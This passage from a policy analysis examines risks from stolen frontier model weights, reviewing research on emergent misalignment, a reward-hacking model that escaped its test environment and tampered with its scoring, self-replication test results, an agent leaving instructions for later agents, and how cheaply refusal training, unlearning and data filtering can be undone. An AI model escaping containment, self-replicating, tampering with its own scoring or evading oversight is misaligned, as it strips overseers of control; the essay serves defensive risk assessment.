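Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, using bad advice in eight fields, from medicine to car maintenance. They also produced misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. In that experiment, a version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. This matters because a thief may well remove the refusals before doing anything else. But a lack of refusal training alone did not cause general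 misalignment. A version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time, and only in a few narrow areas.

Later replications differ on which models are vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on insecure code, trained matching versions on secure code, and compared how each completed 240 neutral sentences. They trained each open model twice with different random seeds. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open models showed it both times, and three more showed it once. Larger models seemed more vulnerable. Of the three with more than 200 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), two showed the effect both times and the third once.

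Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, using 3,202 test items from outside the subject of the training. For each behaviour, they measured how far the rate rose as a share of how far it could have risen:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

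A rise from 20 to 60 per cent would therefore give a shift of 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.001 in one model to 0.565 in another, which had only 14 billion parameters. That model also lost nearly seven percentage points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect reduced ability. Deception rose in every model, though barely in the least affected one.

For a frontier developer, the two results conflict less than they appear to, because the largest model that Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion parameters, so they could not check what happens above 200 billion. Their results do undermine the idea that small models are safe. Neither study lets a developer predict how a particular frontier model would respond. A developer that already fine-tunes a model maliciously to test for misuse could check the same copy for wider misbehaviour with little extra work.

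A thief who wants a good hacking assistant would also train it differently from these researchers, who mostly taught models to give bad answers. An experiment at Anthropic is closer to what might go wrong. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training tasks that allowed reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly, for example by fooling the program that grades it. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. It did not misbehave as much before this training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

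Flawed training tasks are common even at a company that looks for them. In spring 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in its production mix for problems that included reward hacking and broken instructions. In February, it had undone three days of training on Mythos Preview after staff saw signs of cheating. A thief who hurriedly builds a set of hacking tasks might skip these checks and damage the copy without knowing it. The experiment somewhat overstates that danger, because Anthropic chose the 80 tasks for their flaws and a thief's mix would also contain sound ones.

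Competent thieves could also repair the damage. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appeared late in training. In five of seven cases, stopping early avoided it while preserving at least 90 per cent of the skill the model was learning. But someone has to notice the problem first, and a remedy can hide part of it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which three common remedies reduced misalignment but left some that appeared only in particular contexts.

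A damaged copy is more likely to be erratic than to follow a hidden plan. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 says that small changes to the company's normal training have not readily produced models with consistent or subtle bad goals. One model that Anthropic trained to misbehave did so only in some settings. Most of these experiments used older, weaker models, so they are only moderately good evidence about a frontier model stolen today.

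### Whether a copy could keep itself running

An erratic copy is much less dangerous if the thief can switch it off. To survive a shutdown, it would need to copy its weights to another machine with enough chips, start running there and keep going without help.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports tests of the early steps. A model had to break into another computer, copy a set of weights to it and get the new copy working. The closed models could not reach their own weights, so they copied those of an open model, Qwen3.5-122B.

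| Model | Successful replication, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 0% |

Refusals make a large difference to the success rates. GPT-5.4 went ahead in only 36 of 82 attempts, so it succeeded in about 15 per cent of all attempts. Opus 4.6 went ahead in 36 of 40 and succeeded in 73 per cent of all attempts. The figures in the table apply to a thief who has trained the refusals away. All the models were good at breaking into the target, and they differed mainly in whether they could get a working copy running afterwards.

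Success in the real world would be harder. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 244 gigabytes, compared with two terabytes for a frontier model. The larger model needs 25 or more chips, which would be hard to use without their owner noticing. The copy would also have to move terabytes of data without setting off an alarm, pay for computing or keep stealing it, and start again whenever somebody shut it down. Opus 4.6's 81 per cent comes from one test target and doesn't measure how long an escaped copy would last.

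A copy that cannot leave the thief's computers could still continue its activity after a session ends. In AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used. Ending one run and starting another may therefore not stop the activity. The copy could also do damage on those computers if the thief lets it write important code or run experiments that nobody checks.

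### The case that a thief would keep control

A government that steals a model wants it to be useful and to follow instructions, just as the developer does. It has security experts and probably AI researchers of its own. It also has reason to run the copy on an isolated network, both to keep the theft secret and to protect itself against anything the developer may have planted in the weights. It would be very hard for a copy with no outside connection to do what Mythos 5 did in AISI's exercise.

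This argument is strong for a government that uses the copy slowly, on a few well-defined jobs, but weaker for one that stole the model to speed up its own AI research. Strict isolation limits how many researchers can use the model and restricts their access to the outside data and software they need. The value of the theft also falls quickly. If open models catch up in four to seven months, a programme that spends three months testing its stolen copy loses much of its advantage, so the government may decide to test the copy while using it.

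Anthropic's February risk report suggests why that could be dangerous. Anthropic considered serious sabotage by a model very unlikely if people closely review its work, but "highly plausible" if models routinely do major technical work with very little oversight. The probability would also depend on the model's goals and how well people monitored it.

Some evidence points to a lower risk. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed cases. This result applies to the models as their developers trained them, so a thief who changed the weights would have to test again.

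A criminal group would have less computing power than a state and a narrower use for the model. It would also have fewer people who could recognise a fault, and its work would keep the copy online and attacking real targets.

| | Careful state | Hurried state programme | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Analysis and other limited tasks | AI research, with many copies at work | Hacking and extortion |
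| Connection to the internet | None, or tightly restricted | Some, for data and software | Open |
| Further training | Tested before use | Fast, with few checks | Refusals removed, perhaps by someone else |
| Likely response to strange behaviour | Stop and investigate | Work around it | Ignore it if the attacks succeed |
| Likeliest failure | Bad advice that staff trust | Flawed research and code that spread through the programme | Attacks on targets nobody chose |

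A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much the thief's conduct could matter. Suppose a state has a 30 per cent chance of stealing the model. If the state is careful, there is a 2 per cent chance that the copy seriously exceeds its limits within a year and a 5 per cent chance that the state then fails to stop it, so the overall chance of losing control is 0.03 per cent. If the state is in a hurry, those last two chances might be 10 per cent and 50 per cent, which makes the overall chance 1.5 per cent, or fifty times as high. For a criminal group with a 7 per cent chance of getting the weights, a 50 per cent chance of being able to run them, a 10 per cent chance of a serious failure and an 80 per cent chance of not stopping it, the overall chance is about 0.3 per cent.

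The developer won't know which kind of state it faces. If it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the state would hurry, the combined figure is about 0.4 per cent, nearly all of it from the hurried case. Evidence about how quickly a rival is trying to catch up may therefore be more useful than a better estimate of its hacking skill. The harm would also depend on the thief, because a misbehaving model would have far more computing power in a state programme with thousands of chips than on a gang's one rented server.

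Some of this risk would exist without the theft. A state six months from building an equally capable model will soon have to control that model anyway, and its researchers may be no better at controlling it than the stolen one. As with misuse, the developer should count only the risk that the theft adds, which includes the risk during those six months and any extra danger from running a model that the state's researchers did not train. They might understand their own model better because they watched it develop, although Anthropic trained Mythos 5 and was still surprised.

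### Whether developers count the thief's copy

Published assessments appear not to cover the risk that a stolen copy escapes human control. Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 excludes threats in which intentional harm by people plays a central part, and it defines sabotage as something a model does with the access it has inside an organisation. One of its eight named pathways to catastrophe is self-exfiltration followed by autonomous operation, but none covers a copy that a person steals and then fails to control. Because the thief would take the copy intentionally but not intend the later harm, the case fits neither self-exfiltration nor misuse.

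Two of the pathways come close to this case. In one, a model sabotages research at another AI developer, and in the other, a model distorts decisions inside a major government. A state that stole the weights could run its copy in either place. But Anthropic describes these organisations as users of its models, and users get the model Anthropic trained, with any updates Anthropic makes.

Anthropic also relies on things that a thief would change or leave behind. It argues that a model trained by its standard methods is unlikely to have dangerous goals, but this argument is no longer evidence once somebody else has trained the model further. Anthropic admits that its case is weaker against a model that turns dangerous only in certain situations, and it counts on its monitoring and security to manage the remaining risk. For a stolen copy, an assessor could keep the test results on the original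 weights, give no credit for Anthropic's monitoring, and repeat the alignment tests on a version trained further in the way a thief would train it.

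## Choosing safeguards that still work after theft

The table sorts a developer's safeguards by whether they still protect anyone once a thief runs the model on other machines.

| Safeguard | Does it survive theft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on requests and answers | No | They run on the developer's machines and aren't part of the weights |
| Monitoring, identity checks, account bans | No | The thief has no account and sends the developer no traffic |
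| Updates and fixes | No | The developer can't reach the copy |
| Licences and terms of use | No | A thief can ignore them |
| Refusal training | Barely | A short round of training removes it |
| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | Briefly | The knowledge usually stays in the weights, and modest further training brings it back |
| Filtering the training data | Partly | The copy lacks the knowledge, but the thief can train it in or supply it in a prompt |
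| Removable knowledge modules | Only if the stolen file lacks the module | A thief can switch on any module in the file |
| Binding weights to particular hardware | Only while the binding holds | The files are unreadable on other chips, but a thief who breaks the encryption gets the whole model |
| DNA-order screening, software repair, public-health preparation | Yes | They work against the attack itself, whichever model the attacker used |

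A developer that assumes its weights have been stolen has to ask what would still protect people without classifiers and monitoring. Refusal training is part of the stolen weights, so developers can easily overestimate how much it would help. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that after OpenAI released gpt-oss, people made hundreds of versions with the refusals removed.

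Most of the evidence about which safeguards would survive theft comes from research on open-weight models. It applies here because a thief can do anything to the weights that someone who downloads an open model can. The developer of a closed model has one advantage over the developer of an open one, because it can keep different versions in different places and delete the ones it doesn't need.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* singles out two techniques as among the most important: curating the training data, and full-access audits, in which testers can alter the weights as an attacker would. The paper describes its ratings as best guesses. Of the two, only data curation protects anyone after a theft, because an audit measures the danger without reducing it.

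### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering biology that could help with weapons out of a model's training data. They used a language model to extract a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 per cent of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. The researchers used a small classifier to decide which of the rest to remove. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms.

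Researchers filtered some biology text out of their training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions that required judging each answer without seeing the others, but they matched an unfiltered model on other subjects. The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by training the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after the main training.

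Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing facts in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models answered well when given a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. A thief who connects a filtered copy to a search engine may therefore recover much of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a copy would offer limited help, because the thief could use the search engine directly. That point is fair for single facts but less convincing for a long project, where a model might read dozens of papers and find the mistake in someone's procedure.

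Retraining is also cheap if the thief has the right documents. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing. If the cost rose in proportion to model size, undoing the filter on a model 100 times larger would cost less than $10,000, which is within the budget RAND assumes for a lone professional hacker.

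Getting the documents may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues note that the research dataset they used in their attack and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and that data on real weapons might be much harder to assemble. Filtering should therefore delay a small group without expert help longer than a state with its own weapons scientists. How much longer is unknown, because nobody has measured how the quality of a thief's data affects the result.

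Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied a case in which the missing data is easy to get. They trained models on protein sequences instead of text and left out sequences from viruses. Such models can help design medicines but might also help someone design a pathogen. The filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored the lost ability. The most expensive recovery, for a model with 3 billion parameters, cost $47 to $79 in computing.

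Filtering also damaged the protein models unevenly across virus families. When the researchers tested how well the largest model predicted the effects of mutations, they could be confident that filtering had made it worse only for retroviruses. Its predictions for the family that includes influenza barely changed. A developer that looked only at the average might think it had removed an ability that the model still had for the virus that worried the developer most.

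### Stronger filters, and what developers use now

Documents often mix harmless and dangerous material, so deleting whole documents wastes good data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30.

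*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further than filtering by using the removed documents in training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring the model, which had about 1 billion parameters, up to the unfiltered model's level on such papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as much text, but 2 million tokens is still a tiny amount of training. On medical exam questions, the advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

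Some developers already filter their training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, but they publish little about how. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, calling AI companies "incredibly secretive". *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Anthropic in which filtering cut a model's margin above random guessing on a test of harmful weapons knowledge by a third, while preserving its useful abilities. If guessing would score 25 per cent, a cut of that size would lower a model's score from 55 to 45 per cent, and the model would still know a good deal about such weapons.

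There is also evidence against filtering. O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the positive findings are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative ones. In the comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini described earlier, halving several biology datasets seemed to make little difference after hostile training, possibly because half of a large dataset is still enough to learn from. OpenAI's result is therefore better evidence against partial filtering than against the stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, but it comes from a far larger and more capable model.

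### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. One widely used method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes text about the target subject and keeps the activity normal for everything else. Another, circuit breaking, redirects the activity that harmful material triggers. Tamper-resistant training also simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model to withstand them.

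Attackers have broken these methods by training the model further, and according to O'Brien and colleagues, existing safeguards of this kind fail within several hundred steps or fewer. They left one prominent tamper-resistant method, TAR, out of their comparison because two earlier teams had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. The attacker may not need dangerous data. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their circuit-breaking models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the protection quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge.

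Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute say that people can undo current tamper-resistant methods in minutes with dozens of examples. This is probably because training a model after it has learned something leaves most of the knowledge in place and changes only how easily the model uses it. Relearning half-hidden knowledge takes far less data than learning it from nothing.

Circuit breaking is still worth adding to a filtered model because it helps the model resist answering even when the prompt contains the answer, which filtering alone does not. But no combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried held against an attacker who both retrained the model and put the answer in the prompt. A competent thief would do both, so a developer should count circuit breaking as protection only against people who use the stolen model unmodified.

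Some newer methods deliberately keep hazardous knowledge in the model. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes training in which a marker precedes each hazardous sentence, so that the model can learn which material to refuse without losing useful biology. This might make a better product, but the hazardous knowledge is still in the weights after a theft, and a developer should assume that the thief can access it.

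### Knowledge that a developer can cut out

With gradient routing, a developer trains a model so that dangerous knowledge collects in one part of the network, then deletes that part. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved some of a model's neurons for biology and trained the model on English Wikipedia. Text labelled as biology could change only the reserved neurons. They switched those neurons off for text labelled as other subjects, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved neurons to zero.

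After this method, an attacker needed 92 million tokens to restore the lost biology knowledge, the same as after strict data filtering and far more than the 13 million needed after RMU. The method slowed training on general knowledge by 6 per cent.

Gradient routing can cope better with labelling mistakes than filtering does. Labelling is a serious problem because experts can't read billions of documents. Shilov and colleagues point out that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, when set to catch 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, was wrong about more than half of those it flagged. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the whole model learns from it. With gradient routing, much of what the model learns from that document still ends up in the reserved part, because that part already specialises in the subject.

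In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) developed GRAM, a training method that adds a separate module for each subject, in this case virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One training run produced a model with 16 possible combinations of modules. With a module deleted, the model resisted retraining on that subject about as well as a model that had never seen the subject's data. However, the retraining attack used only about 0.5 million tokens, which Roland and colleagues say represents a limited adversary.

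Putting a dangerous ability in a separate module protects against theft only if the developer has deleted that module from the stolen copy. GRAM is commercially attractive because one model can serve ordinary customers with virology off and vetted scientists with it on. If both versions run from the same files, a thief who takes those files gets the virology module too. Roland and colleagues showed that changing a module's setting from zero to one restores the ability. A developer worried about theft has to give up some of that convenience and keep the complete file separate from the version most customers use.

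### None of these tests reached frontier scale

| Study | Method | Largest model | Result under hostile training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtering documents | 6.9 billion parameters | Substantial resistance through 305 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | Filtering tokens | 1.8 billion | Ten times as robust as unlearning |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering plus suppression | About 1 billion | Twenty times the tokens needed after filtering alone |
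| Maiwald and colleagues | Filtering viral proteins | 3 billion | Undone for $47 to $79 |
| Shilov and colleagues | Removable neurons | 254 million | Seven times the tokens needed after unlearning |
| Roland and colleagues | Removable modules | 5 billion | About equal to filtering, in a small attack |

The token counts aren't comparable between studies, because each team chose its own subject and definition of recovery. The models are also tiny by current standards, with some open models now exceeding 200 billion parameters. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports what its researchers believe are the largest gradient routing experiments yet, on a model with 32 billion parameters. But they added removable parts to an already trained model to catch unwanted behaviour, and did not try to remove dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use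 knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

In several of these studies, filtering worked better on larger models, which lost more of the unwanted ability relative to an unfiltered model of the same size and took more computing to restore. But larger models also learn more from each example, so the few dangerous documents that a filter misses may matter more. A frontier model can also work out some facts that weren't in its training data, which a model with 5 billion parameters can rarely do. A developer shouldn't assume the trend holds for a model a hundred times larger without testing its own model.

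### Tying the weights to particular chips

With hardware binding, the developer encrypts the weights so that only approved chips can read them. The chip maker builds a secret key into each chip. Before a machine loads the model, the developer's key server checks that the chip is genuine and running approved software. The chip then decrypts the weights inside a protected area. A thief who copies the encrypted files from a disk or backup can't use them.

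Unlike filtering, binding the weights to approved machines protects every ability at once without making the model less useful to customers. But a thief who takes over an approved machine, steals the keys or reads the weights while the chip is using them gets the complete model. Binding therefore works more like security than like a safeguard inside the model, and the developer should rely on it only against attackers that tests show it would stop.

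The tests would have to include attackers with physical access, because a cloud host's staff could have it. Evidence from filtering or unlearning can't replace these tests. AuthNet would need similar hardware to protect its secret token. Binding also limits the developer to chips that have the feature, and the developer would still have to find and delete older unencrypted copies.

### Defences outside the model

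Some defences make an attack harder to carry out whatever model the attacker used. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. A group with a stolen model and a good plan would still struggle to get the material. Özcan and colleagues call for more rigorous screening of this kind, and for stronger cybersecurity standards at power grids and nuclear facilities. Screening has gaps, since an attacker may need only one careless supplier and a state can make its own DNA. A check against known sequences may also miss a new one designed with a protein model.

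To prepare for cyberattacks, the developer can let software maintainers use a new model before anyone else, so that they can find and repair weaknesses. It should host the model itself and not hand over the weights, which would create more copies to steal. Public-health preparation includes spotting outbreaks early, stocking protective equipment and being able to produce vaccines quickly. These measures also help against natural epidemics, so the money isn't wasted if no theft happens.

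Presuming that the weights have been stolen makes these outside defences a better use of money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer expects $100 million of harm through served access and $60 million through a stolen copy. It can spend the same sum on a better classifier, which halves the harm through served access, or on outside defences, which cut both kinds of harm by 35 per cent. If the developer ignores theft, the classifier looks better because it averts $50 million of harm, while the outside defences avert $35 million. If it includes the stolen copy, the outside defences avert $56 million and the classifier still averts $50 million. The outside defences would also reduce harm from other companies' models, a benefit that a government should count even though the developer may not.

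Work on defences that take a long time to build has to start before the theft. If maintainers need five months to repair the flaws a new model can find, and both they and a thief get the model at launch, some systems stay exposed for up to five months. Giving maintainers the model three months before launch cuts this to two. But if the thief also takes it three months before launch, the exposure is again up to five months. Defenders should therefore get access as soon as the model can find serious flaws, even if the developer is still preparing the product. Users also have to install the repairs quickly, since attackers can turn a published fix into a working attack.

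Public-health measures can take years to build, and no AI company can build them alone. A developer can pay for some of the work and warn governments about what its next model may be able to do. Özcan and colleagues suggest that bodies such as the scientific advisory board of the chemical-weapons treaty organisation exchange information with AI security institutes for this purpose. A developer shouldn't count planned protections when it assesses its model's risk. If DNA screening will improve in two years but the model will be worth stealing next month, the assessment has to use today's screening.

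### Which models to filter

A developer could filter every model, leaving no capable copy to steal, or filter only the most exposed one. In the earlier example, a criminal group had a 13.6 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from at least one of three holders. If all three ran a filtered model and only one of the better-defended holders also kept the capable version, the group's chance of stealing that version would be 2 per cent a year. Most customers would use the filtered model, and the developer could still offer advanced biology capabilities to a few.

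Anthropic gives a vetted biosecurity laboratory as an example of who might need the capable version. That version would be an obvious target for theft, since a thief would know which file to take. Anthropic's account of its ASL-3 safeguards lists exemptions for trusted users and theft of weights among the ways someone could get dangerous help, and considers both unlikely. A special version for trusted users connects the two risks. The developer should store it in as few places as possible, let the scientists use it only through access that doesn't give them the weights, and assess its exposure to theft separately from the ordinary model's.

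O'Brien and colleagues suggest another arrangement, which makes use of the main weakness of filtering. The developer serves one filtered model to everyone and lets trusted users connect it to a private library of sensitive documents. Someone who stole only the weights would not get the library. But the library would be far smaller than a frontier model's weights, so a thief could copy it faster. A thief could also undo the filtering by training the model on the documents that the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish theirs. A developer that filters its data should delete the removed documents or guard them as carefully as the weights.

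Filtering also makes a model less useful to honest users, whether or not anyone steals it. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, filtering out medicine increased a measure of error on biology questions by about a third as much as on medical ones. Vaccine research and weapons research share much vocabulary and many methods, and Roland and colleagues accept that some abilities may be impossible to separate. Multiple-choice tests probably miss part of the loss, so before filtering a frontier model, a developer should have working biologists try a filtered version on their own problems. Filtering is easy to justify if they lose little, but if it would set back a vaccine programme, a small capable version under tight security may be the better choice.

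Data filtering is well suited to virology, which depends on specific facts from a fairly small part of the training data. Hacking is harder to filter out because it draws on programming and general problem-solving, skills that customers pay for. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers, so deleting it shows little about whether a model could still break into a network. Filtering would do even less against a state that wants to transcribe and translate its citizens' calls. Against hacking and surveillance, the developer has to rely on security and on defences outside the model.

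Suppose a developer claims four protections for a model that knows a lot about viruses: it refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests, a classifier screens the rest, the virology module is off by default, and, with the module deleted, 0.5 million tokens of hostile training failed to restore the knowledge. The refusals and the classifier wouldn't stop a thief. Neither would turning the module off, because it is still in the file. The retraining test used a version without the module, which nobody would steal. The test becomes relevant if the developer deletes the module from its customer-facing copies, but it used about 1/600 of the text in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. The developer should repeat it with far more text and a search tool, then check its backups for an older model that still has the knowledge.

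## Setting thresholds for training, internal use and release

A thief can take a model's weights as soon as training produces them, even if the developer never offers the model to customers. A developer that assumes poorly secured weights have already been stolen therefore has to decide before training whether to create the model at all, while it can still avoid making something it can't protect. It decides later whether its staff may use the model, and after that whether to release it to the public.

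### Models that customers never see

Companies did not release several of the most capable models they trained in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, although its staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic finished training the model in July. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished two more unreleased models, Model 3 and Model 4, between August and October.

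Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving the release protected customers, but unless OpenAI also deleted the weights, a thief could still take them and run a model that its own developer had trouble keeping within limits.

Michael Sellitto, a policy head at Anthropic, said that internal models are sometimes weeks or a couple of months ahead of what the public knows about. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports his view that these models may pose the gravest dangers because they are the most capable. Stealing them would also give a thief the longest lead over everyone else.

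A developer can reduce the risk of theft by quickly deleting a model it doesn't need. Suppose a state has a 30 per cent chance of stealing the weights over a year, with the risk spread evenly. If the developer deletes them after one month, the chance that the state has a copy is about 3 per cent. After six months it is about 16 per cent. If the developer cancels the release but keeps the weights, the chance rises to 30 per cent by the end of the year.

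### What withholding a release achieves

Withholding a model is much more effective against people who could reach it only through served access than against those who could steal it. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model good at hacking would cause $160 million of expected harm. Criminals would cause $105 million of this, $95 million through served access and $10 million through stolen copies. Foreign intelligence services would cause the other $55 million, only $5 million of it through served access. Keeping the model internal would cut the expected harm from criminals by about 90 per cent, but from intelligence services by only about 9 per cent.

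A developer with a weak classifier and good security should consider delaying the launch. Delaying won't help much if the classifier is good but security is weak, and the developer then needs to address the risk of the weights being stolen.

Withholding a model can make theft less likely if it lets the developer keep fewer copies, as in the earlier example with three holders. But a company that uses its internal model as heavily as Anthropic used Model 2 may need so many chips that it loses some of this benefit. Withholding can also leave defenders worse off, because a state with a stolen copy could use it to look for flaws in software whose maintainers have no access to the model.

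Limits on internal use mainly reduce the risk that the model misbehaves inside the company. They also help a little against theft, since each employee with access has an account that someone could hijack.

One such limit could favour a thief. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* says he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to stop AI from speeding up its own development faster than people can follow. But a state that stole the model on the first day wouldn't have to wait. It would need time to set the model up, so a 14-day head start would probably help it little. A 90-day head start could help a lot when open models catch up in four to seven months. A law that imposed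 long waits should therefore also require strong security.

### Deciding before the weights exist

A developer deciding whether to train a model has to predict what the finished model will be able to do. It can test smaller models, or checkpoints from early in the training run, and extrapolate from the results. Developers often measure the gap between the tested model and the finished one in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with improvements in how efficiently training uses it. If a developer uses three times as much computing and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

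Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a margin of this kind. The company would test a model each time its effective compute had grown fourfold, and the tests were supposed to give warning while the model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that then grew fourfold before the next test would still be a factor of 1.5 below that level. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not support confident predictions of this sort. It replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement to estimate how further training would affect a model.

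If a developer assumes that its model weights will be stolen, its safety margin also has to cover any capability a thief could add. Suppose the developer considers a model dangerous if it scores 60 per cent on some test. Hostile fine-tuning has added up to 15 points to earlier models' scores, and scores rise by up to 10 points between rounds of testing. The developer should then stop and check its security when the model scores 35 per cent without hostile fine-tuning. If it pauses a training run then, it still has to protect or delete the stored checkpoint.

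Waiting for clear evidence that a model has crossed a threshold can take too long. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" that AI capabilities are improving at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. The words "or expect" let Anthropic act on a forecast.

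Anthropic used that option in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a stock-market filing in which the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In an earlier version, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. If it had crossed the threshold by then, Anthropic finished training two more models before declaring the threshold met.

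### A decision table

The table below gives a default action for each combination of dangerous capability and weak security. The columns show which attackers the developer must assume could have the model. The rows describe what a stolen copy could do after hostile fine-tuning, compared with the best open model.

| What a stolen copy could do | OC3 and above could have it | OC4 and OC5 could have it | Only OC5 could have it |
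|---|---|---|---|
| Little that open models can't | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed |
| Help novices make known biological weapons | Remove the capability from every copy, or delay training | Remove it from most copies and restrict the rest | Proceed, but restrict unfiltered copies |
| Break into well-defended networks on a large scale | Delay training; delete existing copies | Restrict copies; give software maintainers early access | Proceed, with early access for maintainers |
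| Replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons | Delay training; delete existing copies | Remove the capability; delete unfiltered copies | Remove it from customers' copies and restrict the rest |
| Greatly speed up AI research | Delay training; delete existing copies | Restrict copies; delay training the next model | Restrict copies; delay the next model if a state would gain too much |

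"Proceed" means that the risk of theft is no reason to stop. The developer still needs classifiers and monitoring before it releases the model, because criminals who can't steal the weights could still open an account and try to misuse the model. "Restrict" means keeping the weights in as few places as possible and limiting who can access them.

The right response to a dangerous ability depends on who would gain from stealing the model and whether the developer can remove the ability. A state would gain little from a model that helps novices make known weapons, so the main danger is that the state's copy spreads to others. Filtering the training data can reduce what that copy knows. A state would gain much more from a model that can do AI research, and nobody knows how to filter out that ability without ruining the model for the developer's own purposes. If security isn't good enough, the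 developer's remaining options are to keep fewer copies or train the model later.

The last column is the most debatable, because no developer can currently show that its security would stop OC5. A strict rule against training any model that an OC5 state could misuse would therefore ban training such models until SL5 security exists, which might take years. Someone who thinks a rival state's gain from such a theft would be catastrophic should accept that ban, but it will seem far too restrictive to anyone who thinks a state able to carry out the theft would soon build a similar model anyway. Under the table, the decision depends on the developer's estimate of the state's gain, which is also the judgment on which a developer can most easily fool itself.

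Each entry is a starting point, and the earlier cost test can override it. As open models improve, a closed model moves up towards the first row, and its developer can relax its precautions.

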